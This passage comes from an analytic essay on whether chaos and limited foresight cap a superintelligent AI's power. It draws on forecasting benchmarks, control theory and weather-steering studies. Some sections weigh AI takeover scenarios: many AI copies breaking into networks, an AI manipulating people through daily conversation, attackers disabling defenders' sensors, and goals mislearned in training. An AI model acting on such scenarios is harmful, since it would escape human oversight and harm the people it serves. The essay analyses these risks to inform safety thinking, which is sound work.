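| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
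| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman think the work of mayors, members of parliament and chief executives has longer horizons. These groups score lower, though they usually earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

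This is weak evidence. The army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could reach three. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, even though running a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans. The table may also reflect how people get these jobs, since medical schools select on exam results while voters and company boards look for other things.

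AI Impacts defends a weaker version of the argument, in which unpredictability lowers the marginal benefit of intelligence, the improvement in results that each increase in intelligence brings. The skill needed for the best possible performance does not have to fall as a system becomes less predictable, because it is hard to find rules of thumb that work and to know when to apply them. A more intelligent leader still does better, but by less. If companies must choose between candidates with more intelligence and candidates with more charisma, this lower marginal benefit would produce the scores in the table. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete effectively with a superintelligence, since people are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

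Chess partly supports that doubt. In the 1990s and 2000s, as Barak and Edelman note, a person working with a program could consistently beat a program alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. They answer that the real world is much less predictable than chess. That seems reasonable for governing a country but less so for breaking into a computer network, one of the skills they expect AI to master.

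Even if they are right about who would win, poor foresight could still cause a lot of harm in the scenario they describe. People with powerful short-term AI could build and change things much faster than they do now, without seeing any further ahead.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction in 2025 that tests the ceiling argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes them as saying that human performance in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, is already close to the limit set by irreducible error. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

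The most direct test of forecasting ability comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast. The bot team scores zero if the two teams do equally well, and below zero if the professionals do better.

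| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap between professionals and bots so small that two equally good teams would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

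A second test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 its operators announced, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April superforecasters had led the best AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

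But the superforecasters in that comparison answered their questions in mid-2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that they worked under time pressure and without the teamwork that usually improves their results. Some AI systems also get good scores by copying market forecasts. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 these forecasts, it submitted the identical figure on 26 of 122 questions.

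In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked whether anyone on ForecastBench had improved on the market price they were given. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had demonstrably beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the best people and machines both end up near the market price, there may be little left to predict, or any edge may be too small to detect with the number of questions resolved so far.

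The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close. Bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results are public.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because the bots have not outperformed trained humans. But the bots went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year, and we can't yet tell from that progress whether they will stall at the human level or pass it. Most questions in these tournaments also resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting years ahead, which matters most to Barak and Edelman.

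### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves, a coauthor of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks AI forecasters will probably stall. He and his colleagues compared the markets with simple statistical models on American football games and films' box-office takings. The markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. If many people betting money can barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps most of the remaining uncertainty can't be reduced.

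In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than the best people. He argues that 3% is small partly because football leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. A formula that used each team's record improved on one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The market's advantage was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points against 13.5 for the formula that used team records.

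Alexander thinks geopolitics is more predictable than football. He uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Markets beat that by 0.04 in the football data, and Metaculus professionals beat it by 0.13. But this doesn't show how much better anyone could forecast, because some geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and easy questions improve everyone's score.

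To estimate the limit, he uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight about 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30 and professional human forecasters about 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as one of three earlier advances.

| Advance used for comparison | Best possible AI's score | Average forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% |
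|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess player to the best program | 85 | 62% |

The best chess programs can now give a top human player a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He equates three pawns with three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. To apply this to forecasting, he replaces that gap with the one between Samotsvety and the professionals.

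The results depend heavily on the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. The figure of 50 for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 might be more realistic in messier conditions. With 40, Samotsvety leads the professionals by 5 points instead of 15. The second comparison would then give a limit of 45 rather than 65, and the chess comparison about 55. Alexander presents the comparisons as rough analogies. They are probably best read as showing that a few percentage points of room for improvement is plausible, though the true amount could be considerably higher or lower.

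### What a small edge is worth

Moving a forecast from 50% to 54% sounds unimpressive, but small advantages can compound. Consider an idealised bettor who is right with probability p, always gets even odds, and can bet as often as it likes without affecting the odds. Its money grows fastest in the long run if it stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of what it has each time. The average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

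g = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

and its money typically doubles in about ln 2/g bets. A bettor who is right 54 times in 100 should stake 8% each time and will double its money in about 216 bets. One who is right 62 times in 100 should stake 24% and will need about 24 bets.

Unlike these hit rates, Alexander's estimate of 54% is the average probability that a forecaster gives to events that do happen, when the market gives them 50%. A forecaster could reach that average by giving a 64% chance on half the questions and 36% on the other half, if it is well calibrated, so that events it gives a 64% chance happen 64% of the time. It would then pick the winning side 64% of the time and double its money in about 17 bets. With other patterns of confidence, a calibrated forecaster with the same average could have a hit rate as low as 54%.

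Gains are harder to make in real markets than in the idealised bets. Large bets move the price, and AI Impacts notes that patterns tend to disappear once people find and exploit them. Still, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company told him his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, which would take about 380 of the idealised bets at a 62% hit rate or 3,400 at 54%. Such a gain is arithmetically possible, and Alexander believes the claim. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about their results, so this one may not be typical.

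A forecasting edge compounds when an agent can make many bets and survive losing any of them, but an elaborate plot fails if any step fails. If a plot has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it works about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each step's chance to 54% makes that about once in 470, and 62% makes it about once in 120. A modest forecasting edge could therefore make an agent very rich and still leave it unable to rely on an elaborate plot that starts with a change in someone's tone of voice.

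### Beating people rather than physics

Taken at face value, the ceiling argument is too strong, because it would rule out human achievements such as landing on the moon. This objection fails only if people have since found nearly all the world's predictable structure.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, thinks history makes it hard to believe that the best human forecasters have reached the limit of political forecasting. In 1980, someone looking for that limit would have chosen professional pundits. In 2010 they would have chosen individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools. Each time, someone later did better. Humans also did not evolve to do well in forecasting tournaments, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best of them had stopped exactly at the limit.

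This is a good argument that there is some room for improvement, but we can't tell from past broken records how far the next one will go. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room to improve in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

Even a little room for improvement over people may be enough to win a contest, though. Alexander points out that if the best people played chess 99% as well as possible and programs 99.9% as well, the programs could still win every time. An agent competing with people for money, votes or control of a computer network has to outperform them, but it doesn't have to get close to the limits of physics, which constrain them too.

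An AI could also be more capable than people without being better at forecasting. Barak and Edelman note that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, while human brains have stayed much the same. They conclude that cooperation and accumulated knowledge matter more than individual brilliance, and that a very intelligent AI would not automatically end up in charge. But copies of an AI can also cooperate and accumulate knowledge. A hundred thousand copies, each no better at forecasting than a professional forecaster at Metaculus, could try a hundred thousand ways into a network in an afternoon and keep whichever worked. They could also control events instead of predicting them, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in reply to the pinball essay.

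People can respond with copies of their own AI systems, which is Barak and Edelman's main point. The outcome then depends on factors that the prediction horizon doesn't determine: who has more machines, who acts first, and whether people can trust the systems on their side.

### Expecting to lose without knowing how

Unpredictability also seems to be a problem for people who fear a stronger agent, because it is unclear how they can expect the agent to win if they can't predict what it will do.

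*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website Arbital, points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves, though they still knew it would play to win. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, adds that as observers become more confident of a program's strength, they become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

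Eliezer Yudkowsky earlier made a similar point about Kasparov himself in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and they would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player changes who they expect to win, but not which moves they expect.

So people can reasonably fear defeat without knowing step by step how it would happen. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this inference assumes observers know what the system is trying to achieve. Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to checkmate its opponent, but people can't be as sure about the goals an AI learned in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its designers think its goal is to solve mazes, but it may have learned to prefer red floors, and when it gets red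 paint, it starts painting the ground.

One could instead define a system's goal as whatever it tends to bring about, but then observers would have to predict its behaviour before they could know its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that building a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they don't think anyone knows how to do that with an advanced AI.

Chess also leaves very little to chance. Suppose a player has a 54% chance of winning each game in a contest that involves more luck and has no draws. That player is only slightly favoured in a single game, but wins a match of 101 games about 79% of the time. Real conflicts may have only one decisive encounter or thousands of small ones, and the less intelligent side may start with more resources or be able to change the rules. Anyone who expects the more intelligent side to win therefore needs a view about how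 many opportunities that side will have to use its advantage. The argument from chaos has force here, because a conflict decided by one unpredictable event favours the more intelligent side much less than a long campaign does.

The objection about goals is less reassuring than it may look, because observers who don't know an AI's goals can't confidently predict a particular disaster or rule one out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that highly intelligent systems may be inherently unpredictable and therefore inherently unsafe. They say that no agent can know the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated. But if a simple procedure could predict whether an agent's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent agent could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance.

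That argument probably sets too high a standard for a safety test. Most people don't need to work out everything they will do tomorrow to be almost certain that they won't poison their neighbours. Similarly, an observer might learn enough about an AI's motives to rule out deliberate attacks without being able to predict its plans. But that knowledge would not rule out a disaster that the AI itself failed to foresee.

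## Steering a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

Expert pinball players mostly avoid the unpredictability that Jeffrey Heninger described in his essay on the game. They catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. The ball then spends little time in the parts of the table where nobody can predict its path. Heninger called the result "a pretty boring game" and guessed that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

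Gwern Branwen replied that this concession defeats the essay's conclusion. The twelve-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't cap players' scores. According to Gwern, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because of fatigue.

Heninger's calculation still holds for the game he defined, in which the player launches the ball and can then only watch. The AI in the sealed box is like that player, because it speaks once and can't adjust anything afterwards. An AI that runs a chemical plant is more like the professional pinball player using the flippers, because it can keep correcting course.

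Gwern also argues more broadly that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. An agent that reacts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions. One of his examples is the tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. The hot plasma inside is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if nothing held it, but fairly simple control systems can hold it because they react very fast.

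Another example is a robot hand from the Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo that wins at rock-paper-scissors. It watches the person's hand through a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape before the person can react. Someone who picked each move by rolling dice would be unpredictable but would still lose to the robot.

### A forecast of ten steps and control without end

The simplest case is a quantity x that doubles at every step. An agent wants to keep x near zero and can measure it to within 0.001. If the agent measures x once and then only forecasts, its error also doubles at every step and can reach 1.024 after ten steps. If a disaster happens when x passes 1, the agent can no longer tell whether it has happened.

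Now suppose the agent measures x at every step and subtracts the measured value. If x is really 0.0500 and the instrument shows 0.0507, the correction leaves −0.0007, which doubles to −0.0014 by the next measurement. The measurement error is at most 0.001, so x stays within 0.002 of zero after the first correction. This holds for any number of steps, even though the agent never predicts more than one step ahead.

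Delay makes the task harder. Suppose each correction takes effect d steps after the measurement behind it. The agent must forecast x over those d steps, and by then its error has grown to 0.001 × 2ᵈ. After one more doubling, x can be as far from zero as

0.002 × 2ᵈ.

With a delay of five steps, x stays within 0.064. With a delay of nine steps, it can reach 1.024.

The objection that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it is partly true. The agent has to predict the system as far ahead as the time it takes to react, but no further, so a short prediction horizon only defeats an agent that reacts too slowly.

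In the formula, reacting one step sooner helps exactly as much as measuring twice as precisely, which is the trade-off Gwern describes. Control also depends on how hard the agent can push. If its largest push is 0.01, it can hold x only up to 0.02. From 0.03, that push brings x down to 0.02, which doubles to 0.04, and x keeps growing whatever the agent does. A stronger agent can let x stray further before bringing it back, so it can manage with slower reactions or less precise measurements.

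### How much information steering takes

Strength and speed cannot entirely replace information. The data-rate theorem in control theory gives the minimum information a controller needs. If deviations grow by a factor a at every step, the controller must receive more than log₂ a bits per step about the state of the system, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form for systems that can drift in several directions. The minimum is then the sum of the logarithms for all the unstable directions, and directions in which deviations shrink by themselves add nothing to it.

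To see why, suppose the controller knows that x lies in a certain interval. One step later, that interval is a times as wide. The controller then receives a message with M possible values, from which it can at best learn which of M equal pieces of the wider interval contains x. Unless M is larger than a, that piece is at least as wide as the original interval, so the controller's uncertainty never shrinks.

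*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that a controller needs almost no more than this minimum, even when random disturbances keep affecting the system. If every message has the same length, the number of possible messages only has to be the first whole number above the growth factor a. When a is between 1 and 2, two messages are enough, so the controller needs only one bit per step.

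Suppose a is 1.5 and each step adds a random jolt no larger than B. At the start of a step, x is known to be between −C and C, and the sensor reports only whether x is positive or negative. If x is positive, it lies between 0 and C and will grow to between 0 and 1.5C. The controller subtracts 0.75C, which leaves x between −0.75C and 0.75C, plus the jolt. If C starts out large, it shrinks at every step toward 4B. The controller can keep x between −C and C indefinitely, even though the sensor never reports how far x is from zero.

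This scheme fails if even one jolt is much larger than B. Then x can leave the controller's estimated interval, and the controller's pushes are too small to bring it back. Kostina and colleagues solve this by having the sensor occasionally report whether x is still within bounds. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and searches wider and wider intervals until it finds x. Without this check, a controller could work for years and then permanently lose control of the system after one unusually large jolt.

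In pinball, each bounce multiplies an error by at least five, so a controller would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce to hold the ball to a chosen path. A forecaster needs information at the same rate, but needs all of it before the ball moves. Forecasting twelve bounces takes about 28 bits, which is roughly the precision needed to locate the ball to within an atom's width. A controller never needs such precision because it can collect a few bits at each bounce.

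The pinball figure is approximate because the theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect, and a pinball table behaves that way only for small deviations from a given path. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

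*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a similar minimum for the sensors. In a system without random disturbances, their readings must carry information about the unstable part at least as fast as that part expands. Even excellent readings of the rest of the system do not make up for too little information about the unstable part.

### Holding a chaotic system on one of its own paths

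Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that slight adjustments to a single setting, such as a voltage, can make a chaotic system repeat a regular cycle. Their method uses unstable orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat the same cycle forever, but any slight deviation grows and carries it away. A chaotic system typically has a great many of these orbits and passes close to each from time to time.

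The method works as follows.

1. Record the system for a while and look for moments when it almost repeats itself. These reveal the unstable orbits, even if nobody knows the system's equations.
2. Choose an orbit. Use the recording to estimate how fast deviations from it grow and how far a small change in the setting moves the system.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting just enough to put the system on the orbit, or on a path that leads back to it.
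5. Measure the remaining deviation on every pass and correct it in the same way.

In a textbook model of an insect population, if x is this year's population as a fraction of the most the habitat can hold, next year's is rx(1 − x), where r depends on how fast the insects breed. When r is 3.8, the population rises and falls chaotically. A population that started at exactly the equilibrium level, about 0.737, would stay there, but any small deviation from that level changes sign and becomes about 1.8 times as large each year.

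Suppose a manager can change r by up to 0.1. If the population is 0.01 above the constant level, raising r to about 3.893 for one year brings it to within 0.001 of that level. Without the change, it would have swung to 0.018 below. The next change can be about a tenth as large. If the population is more than about 0.011 from the constant level, the permitted change is too small, and the manager has to wait for the population to come closer by chance, which usually takes dozens of years. Halving the permitted change roughly doubles the wait.

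Ott and colleagues name this waiting time and random noise as important issues for the method. Noise can knock the system off its orbit, and then the wait begins again. But later in 1990, another group took the method beyond simulations. They used it on a physical system without equations for that system, and switched the system between two cycles at will.

The controller also needs time to measure, calculate and act. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) addressed systems that move as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. They calculated each correction one or more cycles before applying it, and showed in simulation that this could work. Prediction made up for the controller's lack of speed, as Gwern's claim implies it should.

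These small pushes keep a system doing something it might have done briefly without them. An agent would need to make much larger changes in r to keep the insect population at a level where the model has no such orbit.

### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere has far more variables than an insect population, so researchers began with simple models of it. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used a three-variable model that Lorenz published in 1963. The model's state traces a path shaped like a pair of butterfly wings. It circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at a time that is hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it on one wing.

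One copy of the model served as "nature", and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, taken every eight time steps. One circuit of a wing takes about 75 steps. After each measurement, the controller made three slightly different forecasts. If any of them showed nature crossing to the other wing, the controller nudged nature at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the nudges from the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed on the same wing.

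The following results are for forecasts about four circuits long. Each run lasted 8,000 steps.

| Size of each nudge | Runs that stayed on one wing, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Nudges of 0.05 were less than 4% of the typical measurement error, which was about 1.4. They worked because the same growth that ruins forecasts also amplified the nudges. Larger nudges did worse, partly because the controller sometimes acted on false alarms, and an unnecessary nudge could do damage if it was large.  Small unnecessary nudges were harmless.

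By a rough calculation, a forecast from such measurements would stay useful for only about a twentieth of the 8,000 steps. But the controller rarely succeeded when its forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits, because the model typically takes 2.3 circuits to change wings. If the controller predicted the change too late, small nudges could no longer prevent it.

Two later studies made the toy problem more realistic. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) used a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. The controller could measure only half of them, and it acted only when a forecast for the equivalent of about one day ahead showed an extreme value. It found small, local nudges that made the extremes milder. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) added seasons and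 random noise to another three-variable model. Its controller made corrections when errors were about to grow unusually fast or when the model seemed likely to enter a dangerous state.

Gwern argues that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else must be able to stop one. Even if so, a controller would have to find the right flap and make it amid many other disturbances. Sawada considers nudges that small beyond human ability, and discards the tiniest ones his method proposes because no realistic device could produce them reliably.

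Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, moved from toy models to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. They prepared 101 slightly different versions of the storm, chose one at random to stand in for the real storm, and had the controller start its forecasts from the other 100. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller took new measurements, forecast one hour ahead, and calculated where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm. Its target was a modest rise in the pressure at the storm's centre, from about 955 hPa to 960 hPa, because higher central pressure means a weaker storm.

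The team tried six settings, from one that allowed changes almost everywhere near the storm to one that allowed them in very few places. All but the last weakened the storm to a similar degree and substantially reduced its strongest winds. The controller, which had been given no theory of how cyclones work, mostly removed vapour about 250 km from the centre, on the side with the most active thunderstorms. This deprived the ring of cloud around the eye of heat from condensing water.

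Because the controller kept changing where it acted, the area it treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 km². By comparison, Hlywiak and Nolan estimated in 2022 that weakening a cyclone by cooling the ocean would require treating about 100,000 km².

The experiment gave the controller several advantages that no real one has. The controller could measure wind, temperature and humidity every hour, at every second point of a grid with 5 km spacing, with very small errors. Its forecasts came from the same model that produced the storm, so they had no errors in their physics. The changes in moisture were also large, at about 0.5 grams per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 km², that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Sawada and colleagues write that they weren't trying to show that real cyclones are controllable, and they leave the question of how often such interventions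 would succeed to later work.

People have tried to weaken real cyclones. In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Cyclone Esther, and another aircraft then measured less energetic winds near the eye. Project STORMFURY pursued this idea from 1962 to the early 1980s without establishing that it worked. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) states that no study has yet succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world.

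A storm simulation shows how much harder control is without feedback. Researchers calculated a single change at the start meant to reduce the storm's rainfall by 10% everywhere, and the result came close to that target. The result was less accurate when they aimed for 20%, because their method assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, which holds only for small changes over short periods. A controller that took new measurements along the way could correct such errors before they grew.

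### When a long forecast is worth having

An agent that can keep adjusting may gain little from long-range forecasts, even when they are available. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) examined how useful forecasts over different time horizons are to someone who can change course.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in every period, such as how much a factory should produce. The best choice, θ, changes from period to period. The decision-maker loses ½(X − θ)² for missing θ and ½α(change in X)² for adjusting X, so a larger α means a larger loss from the same adjustment. Because the adjustment loss grows with the square of the change, one large change causes a greater loss than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Early warnings therefore help by letting the decision-maker adjust gradually. In every period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts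 for all future periods.

The best policy is a weighted average of the current X and the expected values of θ for this period and all later ones. The weight on θ in each period is a constant fraction of the weight on θ in the period before. Suppose α is 3, which penalizes adjustment fairly heavily, and losses in the next period count 95% as much as losses now. That fraction is then about 0.55, so expected conditions ten periods ahead get about a quarter of 1% of the weight that current conditions get.

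In the draft version, Millner and Heyen (2018) also imagined giving the decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different lengths. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly and the distant future very uncertain. Every distant period eventually becomes a near one, and a good short forecast can then correct the long forecast's errors. Each period is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods could mean ten days for the weather or two and a half years for quarterly economic figures.

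Long forecasts matter much more when a decision is hard to reverse. The American Economic Association's research summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it two months later. But people sometimes want long forecasts regardless of whether they are accurate. The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, when statisticians found that forecasts for the following month were no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered it, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

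The model assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the environment, which Millner and Heyen consider reasonable for a firm or a small country but not for a very large actor. They say the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than a global effort to limit it. An agent powerful enough to do great harm would probably be a large actor in this sense, so it would have to account for its own actions in its forecasts. The model also assumes that the decision-maker can pay to undo any choice. An agent that can destroy something irreplaceable has more use for a long forecast than the factory does.

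### Where feedback fails

Steering usually takes continued contact. If the agent in the doubling example stops correcting when x is at 0.002, x passes 1 nine steps later. Similarly, an AI that manipulates someone through daily conversation can adapt to each reply, so it doesn't need to predict the replies in advance. But if the conversations stop for a few weeks, some of its influence may fade.

The need for constant steering offers only limited protection against harm, because destruction often needs no upkeep. A plasma stays in place only while it is constantly corrected, and a brief lapse is enough to lose it. Similarly, an agent has to stay involved to keep a company or a country on a particular course, but it may have to succeed only once to wreck a power station.

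Feedback also has to arrive in time. A trading system can measure the effect of a decision within milliseconds, but a government may wait years to see what a school reform has done. A machine that reacts a million times faster than a minister gains little from its speed if it has to wait for the same exam results. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that AI would have a smaller advantage in running a country than in hacking. A slow system is hard to steer when its errors grow faster than feedback arrives. A ship, by contrast, takes minutes to turn, but its errors also grow slowly, so its crew has time to correct them.

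Other agents can use feedback too. Suppose a defender holds x near zero as before, and an attacker adds a push of 0.001 after each correction. The defender's ordinary corrections keep x within 0.004, even if the defender doesn't know the attacker exists. To drive x past 1 in a single step, the attacker would need a push of about 0.5, 500 times as large. A small push therefore has little effect against a defender who measures and corrects quickly, even if the attacker is much more intelligent.

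But the attacker could disable the defender's sensor instead. Starting from 0.002, x passes 1 after only nine steps without corrections. When both agents in a conflict use feedback, the sensors and the links that carry their readings would be obvious targets. Reaction speed also matters. If an AI can change its method of attack every few seconds and the people defending a network meet once a day, the defenders' corrections will usually come too late. Automated defences could narrow that gap.

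Finally, feedback corrects only what the controller measures. Miyoshi and Sun found that their controller could work with measurements of almost any combination of the three variables, but not with the vertical one alone. The vertical variable takes the same values on both wings of the butterfly, so even a precise measurement of it can't show which wing the state is on.

In a more practical example, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, an AI weather model, to search for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce extreme rainfall in a chosen area over the next 12 hours. They tested their method on 219 cases from 2022. They also tried an existing method designed to fool weather models, which removed nearly all the rain from the target area, in some cases without affecting neighbouring regions. They consider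 this physically unrealistic. An agent that plans with an imperfect model can easily find actions that work only in the model.

Their own method reduced the rain by less and produced more believable weather. In their examples, some of the rain moved to neighbouring regions. A controller that measured rainfall only in the target area would count this as a success and do the same in the next storm.

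## How a well-meaning agent does harm it did not foresee

A weather controller with good intentions, accurate instruments and excellent short-term forecasts may still flood one valley when it moves rain there to protect another. Some thinkers expect such cases to become more dangerous as agents become more powerful, because an agent's power to change the world can grow faster than its ability to predict the effects. If they are right, unpredictability is part of what makes a powerful agent dangerous.

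### Power that outruns foresight

In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton gave several reasons why deliberate acts often have results that nobody expected. One is ignorance, because some results depend on too many interacting circumstances for anyone to predict, and others could be foreseen only with study that takes time and energy people need for other things. People also make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may feel that their values require an act, whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which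 made the forecast less accurate.

Most of these reasons have little to do with irreducible uncertainty. An agent that knew far more than people do would make fewer mistakes from ignorance, but it could still care too much about the immediate result. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results are bad.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried that even if people could eventually understand anything a machine did, they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to do it. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He may go bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

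Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the brain gets no signals about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. Similarly, the factory owner has a working off switch but doesn't know he needs to use it. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He saw a similar mismatch in science, where the effects of a discovery can take far longer to appear than a scientist's career lasts, so he rejected the assumption that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

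In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argued that this mismatch between power and foresight had changed ethics. For most of history, he argued, people's acts had small effects close to home, so they needed little foresight, and nobody blamed them for the distant results of a kind and careful act. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, last for generations and often can't be reversed. They also add up, so each generation acts in a world that the previous one has changed, and past experience becomes a poorer guide. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know as much as their power requires. They can't fully meet it, because predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives them the power, so they also have a duty to recognise their ignorance.

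Jonas developed the argument in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which advises people to take predictions of disaster more seriously than predictions of bliss when the stakes are very high. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, describes Jonas's idea of responsibility as a demand that our care for other living things match our power over them.

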